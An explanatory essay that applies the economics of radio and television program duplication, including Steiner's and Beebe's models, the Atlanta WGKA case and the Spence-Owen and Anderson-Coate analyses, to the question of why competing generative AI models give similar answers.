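# What duplication in broadcasting suggests about diversity among generative AI systems

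## What is program duplication, and why compare AI models with it?

Program duplication occurs when two or more radio or television stations offer the same type of program at the same time and so split one audience. A program type, or format, is a category that listeners treat as one kind of offering, such as country music, talk or classical. Since the 1950s, economists have studied why competing stations might duplicate each other's programming even where some listeners want a type of program that no station offers. In this literature, a minority taste is a preference shared by too few people to make them the most profitable audience, whether or not they belong to an ethnic minority. A similar question arises about generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because several companies compete to sell them and researchers have reported that their models often give similar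 answers.

A dispute over one Atlanta radio station shows what is at stake. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on it in *The Citizens Committee to Preserve the Present Programming* (1970). In 1968 Atlanta had some 20 stations, and only WGKA, which broadcast on both AM and FM, played classical music full time. That March, Strauss Broadcasting, which had agreed to buy out WGKA's owner, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, to transfer the station's operating rights. Strauss planned to play a "blend of popular favorites, Broadway hits, musical standards, and light classics" instead. More than 2,000 people protested, but the FCC approved the transfer. When a citizens' group asked for reconsideration, the FCC had Strauss survey local tastes. Of 640 people, 73% preferred a format like the one Strauss proposed and 16%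 preferred classical music. Commissioner Cox, who dissented, estimated that the 16% represented about 100,000 people.

The FCC majority considered the survey decisive, but the judges disagreed. They reasoned that giving most people what they like best might make perfect sense if Atlanta had a single channel. With 20 channels, serving the public interest meant making room for all major parts of the culture wherever that was technically and economically feasible. They sent the case back for a hearing. A weak daytime station in Decatur, ten miles away, still broadcast classical music to part of the city, though the parties disputed how large a part, and Strauss promised some classical music on FM in the evenings.

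Cox also offered an explanation of the sale in his dissent. Classical stations earned less than popular ones, so Strauss could enter the popular market more cheaply by buying a classical station and changing its format. The seller could get a higher price from a buyer who planned to drop classical music than from one who would keep it. Cox believed that WGKA was making a profit. If so, the station lost its format even though a small audience was enough to cover its costs.

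### The economics of a broadcast

Cox's explanation depends on features that set broadcasting apart from a business like selling shoes. Channels were scarce. Wildman and Owen's *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry* describes a period when the FCC severely limited the number of local television outlets, and radio stations needed licenses too. A program also costs the same to make and transmit whether ten people tune in or a million do. Economists call this a fixed cost, and Waldfogel's *Preference Externalities* (1999) points out that developing computer software has the same property. Over-the-air stations cannot shut out listeners who have not paid, so reception is free and the money comes from advertisers, who pay according to the size of the audience.

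Suppose that a program costs K and that advertisers pay p for each listener. A station with n listeners then earns pn − K, however much those listeners value the program. Someone who would pay a lot for an opera broadcast counts the same as someone who leaves the radio on while cooking. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, illustrate the consequence with a market where three quarters of the audience like country music and one quarter like talk. One station for each group might be best for listeners. But if one station already plays country, a second gets three eighths of the market by splitting the country audience and only two eighths by offering talk, so it plays country as well. This is a short version of the argument that the economist Peter Steiner published in 1952.

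Minority tastes vary by place. Country music is the majority taste in Anderson and Coate's example, but according to WNYC's *New York Back In The Saddle With Nash FM* (2013), New Yorkers could hardly find mainstream country on the radio for 17 years, until a station switched to it in January 2013.

Atlanta fits the arithmetic less neatly than it first appears to. If stations split the 73% equally, each gets more than a lone classical station's 16% only when there are four or fewer of them, and one county official complained in an affidavit that popular music stations had "flooded" the area. By audience size alone, a lone classical station should have been the better business. This may be partly because advertisers valued the two audiences differently; Strauss told the FCC that commercial advertisers had never generally accepted classical music. The survey also offered only two choices, so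 the 73% must have included people whose real favorite was rock or country. Whether one program duplicates another depends on how broadly we define program types, and Strauss's show tunes and standards may have been closer to a separate format than to a copy of what other stations played.

Wildman and Owen also question the simplest models' assumption that all programs of one type are perfect substitutes, so that a second country station adds nothing to anyone's enjoyment. If some fans prefer one station's presenters and playlist and others prefer the other's, the second station has some value, though perhaps less than a talk station would. Anderson and Coate object that most of the earlier models fixed the number of advertisements and the price per listener in advance, whereas real stations choose how many advertisements to carry, and listeners dislike advertisements. For this reason, they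 call the older conclusions about programming "suspect", even though they find them intuitively appealing.

### How developers make and sell AI models

A generative AI model produces text, images or other content on request. The most relevant kind here is the large language model, which works mainly with text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models. They first collect and filter examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a set of connected processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then shapes the model's manner, its values and what it refuses to do. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use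 reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. In mathematics or programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is right. Elsewhere, it often depends on which answers people prefer.

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and as with a radio program, that cost does not depend on how many people use it. But each AI answer uses some computing power, while an extra listener costs a radio station nothing. Developers sell access through chat applications and through programming interfaces that let other companies build a model into their own products, and some release models for anyone to download. They also don't have to rely on advertisers for money. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), a theoretical study of how to charge for AI answers, finds that heavy advertising works best where outside competition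 is weak, and that better rivals push a provider toward ad-free answers and subscriptions. Subscribers who value a service highly can pay more for it than those who don't, which radio listeners could not do.

### What "diversity" can mean

People who complain that a medium lacks diversity may mean quite different things. In *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, Napoli (1999) divided diversity, as American communications policy used the idea, into source, content and exposure diversity. Source diversity concerns whether suppliers are really separate and different from one another. Content diversity concerns the range of material on offer, which can be wide even when a single supplier provides all of it. Exposure diversity concerns what people actually hear, watch or read.

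One of these can easily be high while another is low. Atlanta had plenty of stations and still lost its only full-time classical one. Wildman and Owen note that content may instead be more diverse than access when one owner controls access to a cable system with many channels. Exposure can also be less diverse than content. By Strauss's summary, the sheriff of Fulton County, one of 13 prominent citizens he interviewed, had not known that WGKA existed. Its ten years of classical broadcasting had therefore added nothing to the variety the sheriff encountered.

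In *Diversity by design*, a paper for the Canadian government, Helberger, Moeller and Vrijenhoek (2020) argue that exposure matters more as the supply of information outgrows what anyone can read. They add that exposure still depends on supply, because an algorithm can only recommend news that is available to it.

For AI, one can ask whether the companies that build models differ, whether a user can get varied answers from a given model, and whether users see that variety. Someone who uses only one chatbot doesn't benefit from the existence of a very different one. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) comes close to answering the third question by comparing which outlets appear in the news lists that three companies' models and Google News produced on 24 topics. A full answer would also need records of what people went on to read.

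### Style, values and repetition

It also matters how models are alike. They can be alike in style, which covers wording, structure, tone and choice of ideas. They can also be alike in values, which cover the moral, political and cultural judgments in their answers and the way those answers settle conflicts between values. Two models might write in the same cheerful, orderly paragraphs but give opposite advice about whether to report a colleague's misconduct.

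This distinction affects how much the economics of broadcasting can explain. Wildman and Owen separate viewers' enjoyment of programs from the political benefit of citizens encountering a variety of ideas. They leave the political benefit out of their analysis because they see no objective way to quantify it, so the program-choice models deal only with satisfying tastes. If AI models all write alike, the harm is largely that some users' tastes go unsatisfied. If they all lean the same way on moral questions, public debate may also suffer, even if every user is content, and an economist who measured only consumer satisfaction would miss that harm.

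Similarity can occur within one model or between models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Within-model similarity is high if one model keeps answering that time is a river, and between-model similarity is high if all 25 models favor the river. A user stuck with a repetitive model can switch to another, provided the others differ. If each model gives varied answers but all of them draw on the same range, asking again helps but switching does not. Program duplication concerns rival stations in the same hour, so its nearest counterpart is between-model similarity. A station that plays the same forty records every day is closer to the within-model kind. Jiang and colleagues report a lot of both, though *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much their evidence shows.

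### When likeness is harmless or useful

Users want some similarity among AI models. Every competent model should give the same year for the start of the French Revolution. Shared standards can be useful too, for instance if every model refuses to help someone poison a neighbor. A model that got the date wrong or helped with the poisoning would add variety, but not a kind worth having.

Jiang and colleagues made a similar distinction among real requests to the model GPT-4. They counted 26,070 open-ended requests, which have many good answers, and 8,817 closed-ended ones, so about three quarters left room for variety. The proportion may not hold for AI use in general, because the researchers kept only short English requests from single exchanges and used another model to sort them. Some requests also call for both agreement and variety. For example, the study classes explaining a concept as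 open-ended, but a reader would presumably want the facts to agree and the examples to differ.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines diversity relative to context. A text is rare if the model, given a certain prompt, is unlikely to produce it or anything similar. Diversity is the average rarity of the model's outputs, and the context determines which features matter. Ten sonnets about ten different cities would be diverse for a travel editor but monotonous for an editor who wanted a range of verse forms.

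The media scholar Karppinen likewise stresses, in *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, that diversity may be desirable or problematic depending on the context, and sets out four standards that Denis McQuail proposed. Media might reflect the groups in society in proportion to their size, give every viewpoint equal access regardless of its popularity, offer individual consumers a wide choice, or favor new ideas for their own sake. These standards can conflict. In Atlanta, proportional reflection would have meant about three classical stations out of 20, while one good station might have satisfied the standard of consumer choice. An AI model asked about a contested moral question would mention a rare view rarely under proportional reflection, but give it as much room as the common view under equal access. The economists' models are closest to the standard of consumer choice, and a market that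 meets that standard may not meet the others.

### The comparison as a hypothesis

Little published work applies the program-choice models directly to AI, so the comparison draws on two literatures that have mostly developed separately. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), one of the closest papers, studies competition among AI providers but situates its work in research on competing prediction models. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), a law article, draws its parallel from social media regulation.

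The hypothesis is that companies that must recover a large fixed cost from many users will aim their models at the same majority tastes. Their models would then become similar in style, and perhaps in values, and no model would be made for people with minority tastes. Similar answers alone would not confirm this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on text that other models generated, may explain part of the similarity they found. Models could become similar in this way even if no company chose to aim at the majority, and changing commercial incentives would not remove that cause.

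A technical difference also casts doubt on the comparison. A radio station sends everyone the same program at once, whereas a model writes each answer on request and could serve a country fan and a talk fan at the same time. This suggests that the scarcity that drove duplication in radio has no obvious equivalent in AI. But post-training gives every model a default way of responding, and users who never ask for anything else get that default. How much the comparison explains therefore depends a good deal on how often users ask for something different.

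## Why would competing stations offer the same kind of program?

In a 1952 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Peter Steiner asked how well competition worked in radio. He concluded that when there are few stations, a single owner of all of them may satisfy more listeners than rival owners would.

### Steiner's model

Brenner, in *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes* (1978), lists eleven assumptions behind this conclusion. Several describe the radio business around 1950, with its fixed program costs and free reception. Another is that each station tries to attract as many listeners as it can in every period, which Steiner took to be a quarter of an hour. The list also includes the assumptions that programs fall into distinct types, that a definite number of people will listen to each type, and that hearing a program does not change anyone's taste.

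Steiner's argument depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first is that stations broadcasting the same type at the same time divide its audience equally. The second is that listeners have no second choice, so they switch off if they cannot find their favorite type. Steiner also reasoned from markets with one large group of listeners and several much smaller ones, though he did not claim that real tastes were always so uneven. Later in the article he relaxed six of his eleven assumptions, including the equal split and the lack of second choices, but most subsequent accounts discuss the strict version.

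Suppose n stations already offer a type of program with an audience of A. A new station that copies them will get A/(n + 1) listeners. It will therefore copy them whenever A/(n + 1) is larger than the audience it could get from any other type.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 listeners, 750 want only country music, 170 want only talk and 80 want only classical music. The table shows how many listeners each new station could expect with each type of program.

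| Station | Country | Talk | Classical | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 170 | 80 | Country |
| 2 | 375 | 170 | 80 | Country |
| 3 | 250 | 170 | 80 | Country |
| 4 | 188 | 170 | 80 | Country |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 80 | Talk |
| 6 | 150 | 85 | 80 | Country |
| 7 | 125 | 85 | 80 | Country |
| 8 | 107 | 85 | 80 | Country |
| 9 | 94 | 85 | 80 | Country |
| 10 | 83 | 85 | 80 | Talk |
| 11 | 83 | 57 | 80 | Country |
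| 12 | 75 | 57 | 80 | Classical |

The first four stations all play country. The fifth plays talk, but the town gets a classical station only with the twelfth, after nine country stations and two talk stations. Each owner makes the best choice available given what the other stations already play, and none could gain by switching afterwards. This happens even though no owner dislikes classical music or misjudges the audience.

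The same reasoning limits how large a neglected group can be. If a group has no station, every station must have at least as many listeners as the group has members, because a station with fewer would gain listeners by switching to that group's program. With N stations, their audiences and the neglected group therefore total at least N + 1 times the size of the group, so the group cannot be larger than 1/(N + 1) of all listeners. Talk fans make up 17% of the town, slightly more than a sixth, so five stations are enough to bring them a program. Classical fans make up 8%, slightly more than a thirteenth, so they need twelve.

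The number of stations needed before one serves a minority therefore depends on how unevenly tastes are divided. In Brenner's example, an imaginary county has 600 people who want Top 40 music, 250 who want classical, 175 who want news and 115 who want religious programs. The third station already chooses classical music and the fifth chooses news, but none chooses religious programs until the ninth.

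Costs can stop this process early. If a station in the town of 1,000 needs 100 listeners to survive, no more will enter after the eighth, since a ninth would get only 94. The town then has seven country stations, one talk station and no classical music. More licenses would not help the classical fans, because there are only 80 of them, too few to support a station.

These examples have few stations, and Brenner objects that many real markets had far more. Chicago had 61 radio stations when its listeners went to court over the loss of a classical one. By the limit above, any group larger than 1/62 of the audience, or about 1.6%, should have had a station there, provided it could pay for one. An essay in The New York Review of Books made the same point about television, arguing that if 36 channels were showing soap operas, at least one would try ballet. In Steiner's model, this is true only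 if ballet's audience is more than a thirty-sixth the size of soap opera's and large enough to cover the cost of the channel. The model therefore predicts that with many channels, duplication will continue but fewer people will be left out. If a sizable group is still neglected in a city with dozens of stations, there must be some other explanation.

### One owner instead of many

If the town had only three channels, three rival stations would all play country, reaching 750 people and leaving 250 with nothing to listen to. A single owner of all three would instead run one country, one talk and one classical station, because a second country station would only take listeners from the first, whereas a talk station would add 170 people and a classical station another 80.

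This comparison made Steiner's article famous, but its result depends on cost as well as ownership. The owner will offer classical music only if an extra channel costs less than the revenue from its 80 listeners. If each channel needs 100 listeners, as in the earlier example, the owner will also leave out classical, as competing stations would, and run one country and one talk station. Those two stations would reach 920 people, the same number that eight competing stations would reach if the town had unlimited channels.

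In this strict version of the model, a single owner offers more variety only while channels are scarce. Wildman and Owen credit later work by the economist Jack Beebe with showing that competing stations eventually supply every type whose audience can cover its costs as channels are added. In Steiner's model, a single owner would supply the same types at a lower cost, since it would not pay for six extra country stations. That saving would be smaller if listeners valued some choice among country stations.

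An owner might also duplicate its own programs to keep a rival out. Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* (2008) works through a television example, and the same idea applies to the town of 1,000. Suppose a fourth channel becomes available and a newcomer needs 200 listeners to survive. If the owner is running country, talk and classical, the newcomer can play country and attract 375 listeners, leaving the owner with 625. If the owner plays country on all three channels, the newcomer can expect at most 188 listeners and will stay away. The owner then keeps 750 listeners, and the talk and classical fans have no station.

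This strategy works only if the newcomer expects the owner to keep the same programs after a rival arrives. Spitzer thinks a sensible newcomer would expect the owner to adjust, and adds that new stations rarely had a chance to enter small American television markets anyway. But the example shows that even if viewers have no second choices, an owner of every channel may not offer variety unless it also feels safe from competition.

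### Beebe's reply

*Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) offered counterexamples to Steiner's result. Beebe mainly objected to the assumption that people switch off when they cannot find their favorite type of program. According to *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005), Beebe took a series of imaginary audiences with different group sizes and preferences, and calculated what competing stations and a single owner would offer to each. Beebe fixed the number of channels in some calculations and let it depend on the cost of running a channel in others.

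Suppose that talk and classical fans in the town of 1,000 will listen to country if they can find nothing better. A single owner can now reach everyone with one country station. Adding a talk station would please 170 people, but they are already listening, so it would use another channel without bringing in more revenue. The owner will therefore never offer talk or classical music, no matter how many channels it has or how cheap they are.

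Competing stations still have a reason to offer talk and classical. The first five stations all choose country, since even the fifth can expect 200 listeners that way. The sixth would get only 167 from country, so it chooses talk and gets 170. The thirteenth is the first to choose classical. Because people are willing to accept country, each minority format appears one station later than in Steiner's version under competition, and never appears under a single owner. A competitor gains by attracting listeners who are settling for another station's program, but a single owner already has those listeners and gains no audience by offering what they prefer.

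Most people in this town still like country best, but the problem is worse when the program that everyone will accept is hardly anyone's favorite. Economists call such a program a common-denominator program. For example, three groups of 400, 350 and 250 people might each have a different favorite but all accept soft pop. A single owner would broadcast only soft pop, on one channel, and nobody would hear their favorite. Two competing stations would also both play soft pop, because sharing its audience would give each of them 500 listeners, while the largest group's favorite would attract only 400. A third station would play that group's favorite. Each soft pop station would then have 300 listeners, and one of them could gain by switching to the favorite of the group of 350.

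The more divided the audience is, the more stations must compete before one stops offering this kind of program. If the same 1,000 people belonged to ten groups of 100, the first nine stations would all play soft pop. Beebe's reply is therefore a weaker defense of competition than it may seem, since a few national networks facing a very divided audience could behave much as a single owner would. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice*, which examines American broadcasting policy, suggests that television networks did something like this. It describes "least objectionable program" viewing as a well-known phenomenon, in which networks aim at people's second choices because these are more alike than their first choices.

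### When people will accept only some of what they don't like

Most people probably fall between Steiner's listeners and Beebe's, and will tolerate a second choice for a while or on some evenings. Brenner complained in 1978 that nobody had shown that most listeners lack a second choice, and added that radio had changed since Steiner wrote. Around 1950 listeners had tuned in for a particular program, but by 1978 they moved between stations according to what was playing, often at the push of a button.

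A single owner who adds a minority format gains only the listeners who would otherwise switch off. If half the talk fans would listen to country and half would switch off, a talk station would bring the owner 85 new listeners instead of 170. The owner would add it only if the channel cost less than the revenue from those 85 listeners. As more talk fans become willing to settle for country, the number of new listeners falls towards zero.

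Spitzer applies this idea to local television news, using an example market of 1,000 viewers and three stations. Moderate news is preferred by 700 viewers, liberal news by 150 and conservative news by 150. Viewers spend most of their ten hours a month with news that suits them and the rest sampling other stations. Three rival stations would all choose moderate news, which gives each about 2,333 viewer-hours a month, because a station that switched to a conservative slant would get only 2,050. If one company owned two of the three, however, it would usually give one of them a liberal or conservative slant. It would do so if minority viewers would watch moderate news for no more than about half as long as the news they preferred. If they would watch moderate news for longer than that, the company would show it on both stations or stop providing news on one.

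Spitzer argues from this that regulators should presume mergers in small television markets are good for diversity. The example is useful because it covers cases between full monopoly and full competition, which neither Steiner nor Beebe concentrated on. But it does not establish the presumption, because Spitzer had no data on how much second-choice news people would watch and acknowledged that the likelihood of each outcome was unknown. The article also grew out of consulting work for the National Association of Broadcasters, the American station owners' trade group, although Spitzer says the association did not pay for the article and would disagree with parts of it.

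### Which arrangement serves more people?

In the town of 1,000, competing stations may let more people hear their favorite type of program than a single owner would, or fewer. The next table gives the numbers, assuming that 75 listeners are enough to pay for a station.

| Channels | No second choices: rivals | No second choices: one owner | All accept country: rivals | All accept country: one owner |
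|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
| 6 | 920 | 1,000 | 920 | 750 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |

If listeners accept only their first choice, the single owner does better on this measure until the town has enough channels for competing stations to catch up. If everyone will accept country, the owner never does better, and falls behind when the town gets a sixth channel. With three channels, the owner and the rivals offer listeners the same thing, but the owner uses one station and the rivals use three, so a purely economic comparison would favor the owner.

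The table changes again if costs rise. If a station needed 180 listeners, no arrangement would provide talk or classical music in this town, and the only question would be how many country stations it would have. *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising* (Cunningham and Alexander, 2002), a research paper for the FCC, similarly summarizes Beebe as concluding that the best market structure depends on what viewers prefer and how many channels are available. Brenner was more pessimistic and thought that, without reliable evidence about second choices, nobody could say whether competition or central control would produce more diversity.

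Counting the people who get their favorite type also ignores how much a classical fan minds hearing country instead, and it treats all programs of one type as equally good. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?*, a later study of commercial television, lets stations choose the quality of a program as well as its type. It finds that stations in a market with more competitors may provide lower-quality programs, and that extra channels do not necessarily make viewers better off. This is plausible in a town where the eighth station gets 107 listeners and the first once had 750, because a smaller audience pays for a smaller budget. Beebe's argument for more channels and more competition therefore concerns the range of program types, and the programs themselves could still be less well made.

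### Rivals who move to the middle

Steiner sorted listeners into separate groups, whereas the economist Harold Hotelling had placed customers along a line in 1929. Applied to radio, the line might run from 0 (all talk) to 100 (all music), with listeners spread evenly along it. Each person chooses the station closest to their ideal mix. If one station is at 30 and another at 60, the first gets everyone below 45. By moving to 59 it would get everyone below 59.5, and the second station could then gain listeners by moving to just below 59. Both have a reason to keep moving until they are at 50, where each has half the audience. Anderson and Gabszewicz note that Kenneth Boulding later named this the Principle of Minimum Differentiation.

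Hotelling's duplication resembles Steiner's but has a different cause. Steiner's stations copy one another because one group of listeners is much larger than the rest. Hotelling's do so even though tastes are spread evenly, because listeners at the edges have no better option and each station can move away from them without losing them. This requires listeners to accept something other than their ideal program, and in this respect Hotelling's audience is closer to Beebe's than to Steiner's.

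The pull toward the middle is also weaker with more stations. Four would settle in two pairs, at 25 and 75. Three would never settle, because the outer two would close in on the middle one until it jumped to the outside. According to *The advertising-financed business model in two-sided media markets* (Anderson and Jullien, 2016), markets with six or more stations have several possible stable arrangements, in which some positions earn more than others. Early entrants may also space themselves out so that no newcomer can fit profitably between them. The market could then offer less variety than the number of stations it can support financially would suggest.

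Small changes in how people choose can remove the result. Anderson and Gabszewicz describe a model by Cancian, Bills and Bergstrom (1995) in which two television channels decide when to broadcast the evening news, and viewers want to watch it as soon as they get home. If one channel picks a time when more than half the viewers are home, the other can take most of the audience by starting just before it. If one picks an earlier time, the other does best by choosing the latest possible slot and taking everyone who gets home between the two broadcasts. No pair of times is stable, so the channels do not settle on the same time in the middle of the evening.

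### The spatial critique

The legal scholar Christopher Yoo has argued that spatial models like these are a better guide than Steiner's. Spitzer reports Yoo's main objections to Steiner's model. It assumes a fixed set of program types, but broadcasters invent new ones. Like Wildman and Owen, Yoo also thinks a second station in a format may add real variety. And because the model leaves out prices, it cannot show how much consumers gain or lose. Yoo therefore doubts Steiner's conclusion that concentrated ownership promotes variety.

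The objection about types is strong, as the Atlanta case suggested, but arranging programs on a line also has problems. Spitzer points out that political news fits reasonably well on a line from left to right, but that nobody could put jazz, sports talk, religious and salsa stations in a single order. The best attempt Spitzer found to map television viewers' tastes needed four dimensions. Cunningham and Alexander add that location models become hard to work with when there are many firms, and most broadcasting markets have more than two.

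Spatial models also give conflicting predictions. In Hotelling's model above, a station that moves closer to its rival only gains listeners. But if stations also compete in some other way, moving closer makes that competition fiercer. For example, listeners who dislike advertisements would all choose whichever of two identical stations carried fewer, so each station would keep cutting its advertising until neither earned anything. Stations that differ can carry more advertisements without losing all their listeners. In one standard version of the model, Anderson and Jullien explain, the incentive to differ is so strong that two stations move to opposite ends of the line. In other versions they stop somewhere in between, and they move closer together as listeners mind advertising less.

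Two stations as far apart as possible would fit listeners' tastes no better than two identical stations in the middle. With stations at 0 and 100, listeners are on average 25 points from the nearest one, the same as when both are at 50. The best positions for listeners are 25 and 75, which cut the average distance in half.

In the 1977 Spence-Owen model, which Wildman and Owen also review, programs can vary continuously, and stations neither copy each other exactly nor separate completely. Competitors still crowd into the parts of the market with the most viewers, because taking some of a rival's large audience is more profitable than starting something new for a small one. Steiner's prediction of identical programs therefore depends on his rigid program types, but the tendency to cluster around popular tastes does not. That tendency weakens when stations have a strong reason to avoid close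 competition, as they may when listeners dislike advertising.

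## Why can minority tastes go unserved even when channels are plentiful?

In the town of 1,000 listeners, opening more channels does not help the 80 classical fans if an audience of 80 cannot cover a station's costs. How much they lose depends on how much they would have enjoyed the station. Steiner's and Beebe's models rank each listener's preferences but do not measure how strong they are. Spence and Owen (1977), in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare*, took account of what people would pay, which makes it possible to compare a program's value with its cost.

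### A small audience that cares a lot

Suppose a program costs $100 and advertisers pay $0.20 per listener. A station then needs 500 listeners to break even. The table adds imaginary figures for how much people value each type of program.

| Program | Listeners | Value to each | Total value to listeners | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 750 | $0.50 | $375 | $150 |
| Talk | 170 | $0.30 | $51 | $34 |
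| Classical | 80 | $5.00 | $400 | $16 |

One station plays country and makes a $50 profit. A second country station would get half the audience and take in $75, less than the $100 it costs to run a station, so it stays out. The town has only one station even if dozens of frequencies are free, and classical fans go unserved although no station duplicates another.

Classical music is worth slightly more in total to its 80 listeners than country is to its 750, but a classical station brings in only $16 from advertisers. They would have to pay $1.25 per listener to keep it on the air. Advertisers may pay extra for an audience that is rich or hard to reach, but they have no reason to pay extra for one that loves the program.

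A talk station would also fail, but rightly so, because the program would cost $100 and bring only $51 of value to listeners and $34 from advertisers. An unserved minority therefore doesn't prove that the market has failed. A worthwhile program goes unprovided when its cost per listener is more than advertisers will pay but less than the program is worth to the average listener. Classical music meets this condition because it costs $1.25 per listener, while advertisers will pay $0.20 and the average listener values it at $5.00.

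According to Wildman and Owen, the Spence-Owen model shows that competition for advertising is biased against small audiences, strong preferences and expensive programs. The bias against expensive programs is the least obvious. Suppose that a station can collect half of what its program is worth. A program that costs $100 and is worth $400 earns $200 and survives. A program that costs $1,000 and is worth $1,300 earns only $650 and does not survive, even though it too would create $300 more in value than it cost.

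### Charging the listeners

If the classical station could charge for reception, it could set any price between $1.25 and $5.00 and stay in business. Wildman and Owen report that competing pay services are much less biased than advertising-funded ones, because prices reflect how much people value the service. In the Spence-Owen model, competition between pay services would probably, though not necessarily, be more efficient than competition for advertising if the number of channels could grow without limit.

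American broadcasters had limited freedom to charge viewers for programs. Owen (1974), in *Economics and Freedom of Expression*, describes an FCC rule that denied the public any right to contract with broadcasters to pay for them. The courts upheld the rule.

Charging would not make every worthwhile program profitable, because a station usually has to set one price for everybody. Suppose that of the 80 classical fans, eight would pay $10, 24 would pay $2.50 and 48 would pay $1. The program is worth $188 to them altogether and costs $100. The station could sell to eight people at $10, 32 at $2.50 or all 80 at $1, but it would collect only $80 in each case. Even if it charged $1 and also earned $16 from advertisers, it would be $4 short.

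If all 80 fans had valued the program equally, at $2.35 each, the station could have collected nearly $188. The remaining bias is therefore against programs that a few people love and others only like. A station could avoid this bias by charging each person a different price, but it would need to know what each person was willing to pay.

### Letting stations choose how much to advertise

These examples assume that advertisers pay a fixed price and that advertisements don't annoy audiences. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 2005), a revision of a paper first written in 1999, drops both assumptions. In its model, two channels can each carry one of two equally popular types of program. A station that runs more advertisements annoys its audience and must also lower its price to find more advertisers. Each station runs the number of advertisements that brings in the most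 revenue.

Anderson and Coate found that stations may run too many advertisements or too few. Stations consider the annoyance advertisements cause only when it drives viewers away, so they run too many if viewers strongly dislike advertising. But each station is the only way to reach its audience at that moment, so it can keep advertising prices high by limiting slots. If viewers hardly mind advertisements, these limits exclude some advertisers whose messages would have done more good than harm.

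The number of programs may also be too high or too low. Suppose 1,000 people will watch whatever is on, hardly mind advertisements, and bring in $0.20 each in advertising revenue. One station already serves all of them. A second station with the other type of program would attract half of them and earn $100, so it will enter if its costs are $80. But if having a choice of programs is worth an average of only $0.05 per viewer, the audience gains $50 from a station that costs $80. Advertisers gain nothing, because they could already reach everyone. The second station profits only because it takes half of the first station's revenue.

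Now suppose that the better choice is worth $0.15 to the average viewer and that a station costs $120. The second station would give viewers $150 of value, but it would still earn only $100, so nobody starts it. In general, with N viewers who bring in R each, the second station enters if it costs less than NR/2. It is worth having only if it costs less than Ng, where g is the average viewer's gain from it. Nothing in the market makes NR/2 equal to Ng.

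Subscriptions do not reliably correct the error. Suppose the better choice is again worth $0.05 to the average viewer and a station costs $80, but advertising brings in only $0.15 per viewer. A second station would earn only $75 from advertising, so it would stay out, as it should. If stations can also charge viewers, each of two competitors earns $100 in Anderson and Coate's model, so the second one enters and society spends $80 to gain $50. Charging can also shut out people a station could serve at no extra cost, a drawback that Anderson and Coate trace to the economist Paul Samuelson.

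Subscriptions work much better when viewers dislike advertisements more than any advertiser values reaching them. Programs are then best without advertising, and only viewers can pay for those. In an earlier version of the model, Anderson and Coate found a case in which subscriptions led to exactly the right programs, but the two broadcasters kept all the benefit.

The same earlier version also covers the case where two country stations differ enough that some fans prefer one and some the other. When viewers hardly mind advertisements, both stations choose the majority's type if the minority is less than half the size of the majority. But society would be better off with one station of each type as long as the minority is at least a third the size of the majority. In a town with 750 country fans and 300 talk fans, both stations would play country when one should offer talk. For smaller minorities,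 the better pairing depends on how much country fans gain from a second country station. Anderson and Coate could not rule out the opposite mistake, in which stations offer different types although two stations of the popular type would be better.

Their work is a good reason to doubt that commercial broadcasting always supplies too little. It answers Spence and Owen less well on small groups with strong tastes, because the main model has two groups of viewers of equal size and, overall, equally strong tastes. A classical station in the town of 1,000 would need more than six times as much advertising revenue per listener to cover its costs, and it could hardly get that by adjusting the number of advertisements.

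### How other people's tastes affect what is available

If there were 420 more classical fans, they could support a station through advertising alone. Waldfogel calls this a preference externality, meaning that other consumers' tastes affect a person's options because those tastes determine which products can cover their fixed costs. Someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too.

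People can be made worse off by the arrival of others with different tastes. In Waldfogel's example, a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five people will eat only apples, and another five prefer bananas but will buy apples if there are no bananas. An apple seller can serve all ten. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, including the five who had been settling for apples. The apple seller is left with five customers and closes, so the people who eat only apples have nothing to buy, though their number and tastes have not changed.

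The newcomers here do not outnumber the apple eaters, so the group that causes the loss need not be a majority. The loss happens because the apple eaters depended on customers who were ready to leave. If a seller needed only one customer, both kinds of fruit would remain on sale.

Wildman and Owen describe a similar loss when a new technology lets a business charge for programs. Suppose that 300 of the town's 750 country fans would rather hear bluegrass, which they value at $1, and that a new service sells it for $0.40. They all switch, because each gains $0.60 from bluegrass instead of $0.50 from free country. The bluegrass service earns $120 and covers its $100 cost. The country station now has 450 listeners and earns $90, so it closes. The 300 bluegrass fans are each $0.10 better off, but the remaining 450 country fans each lose something worth $0.50 to them. In 1985, Wildman and Owen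 had not yet seen cable or video recordings eliminate a whole type of program from older broadcasters, but some major boxing matches had moved to pay television.

### Evidence from 246 radio markets

Waldfogel looked for these effects in 246 American radio markets in 1997, using data on nearly 6,000 stations in more than 40 formats. The ratings company Arbitron had estimated the share of people who listened to the radio for at least five minutes in an average quarter of an hour, with separate figures for Black listeners in 100 markets and Hispanic listeners in 51. Waldfogel counted a format as targeted at a group if that group made up more than half of its national audience, and used "white" for everyone who was not Black. The average market had 24.5 commercial stations, including 1.9 targeted at Black listeners and 1.1 at Hispanic listeners.

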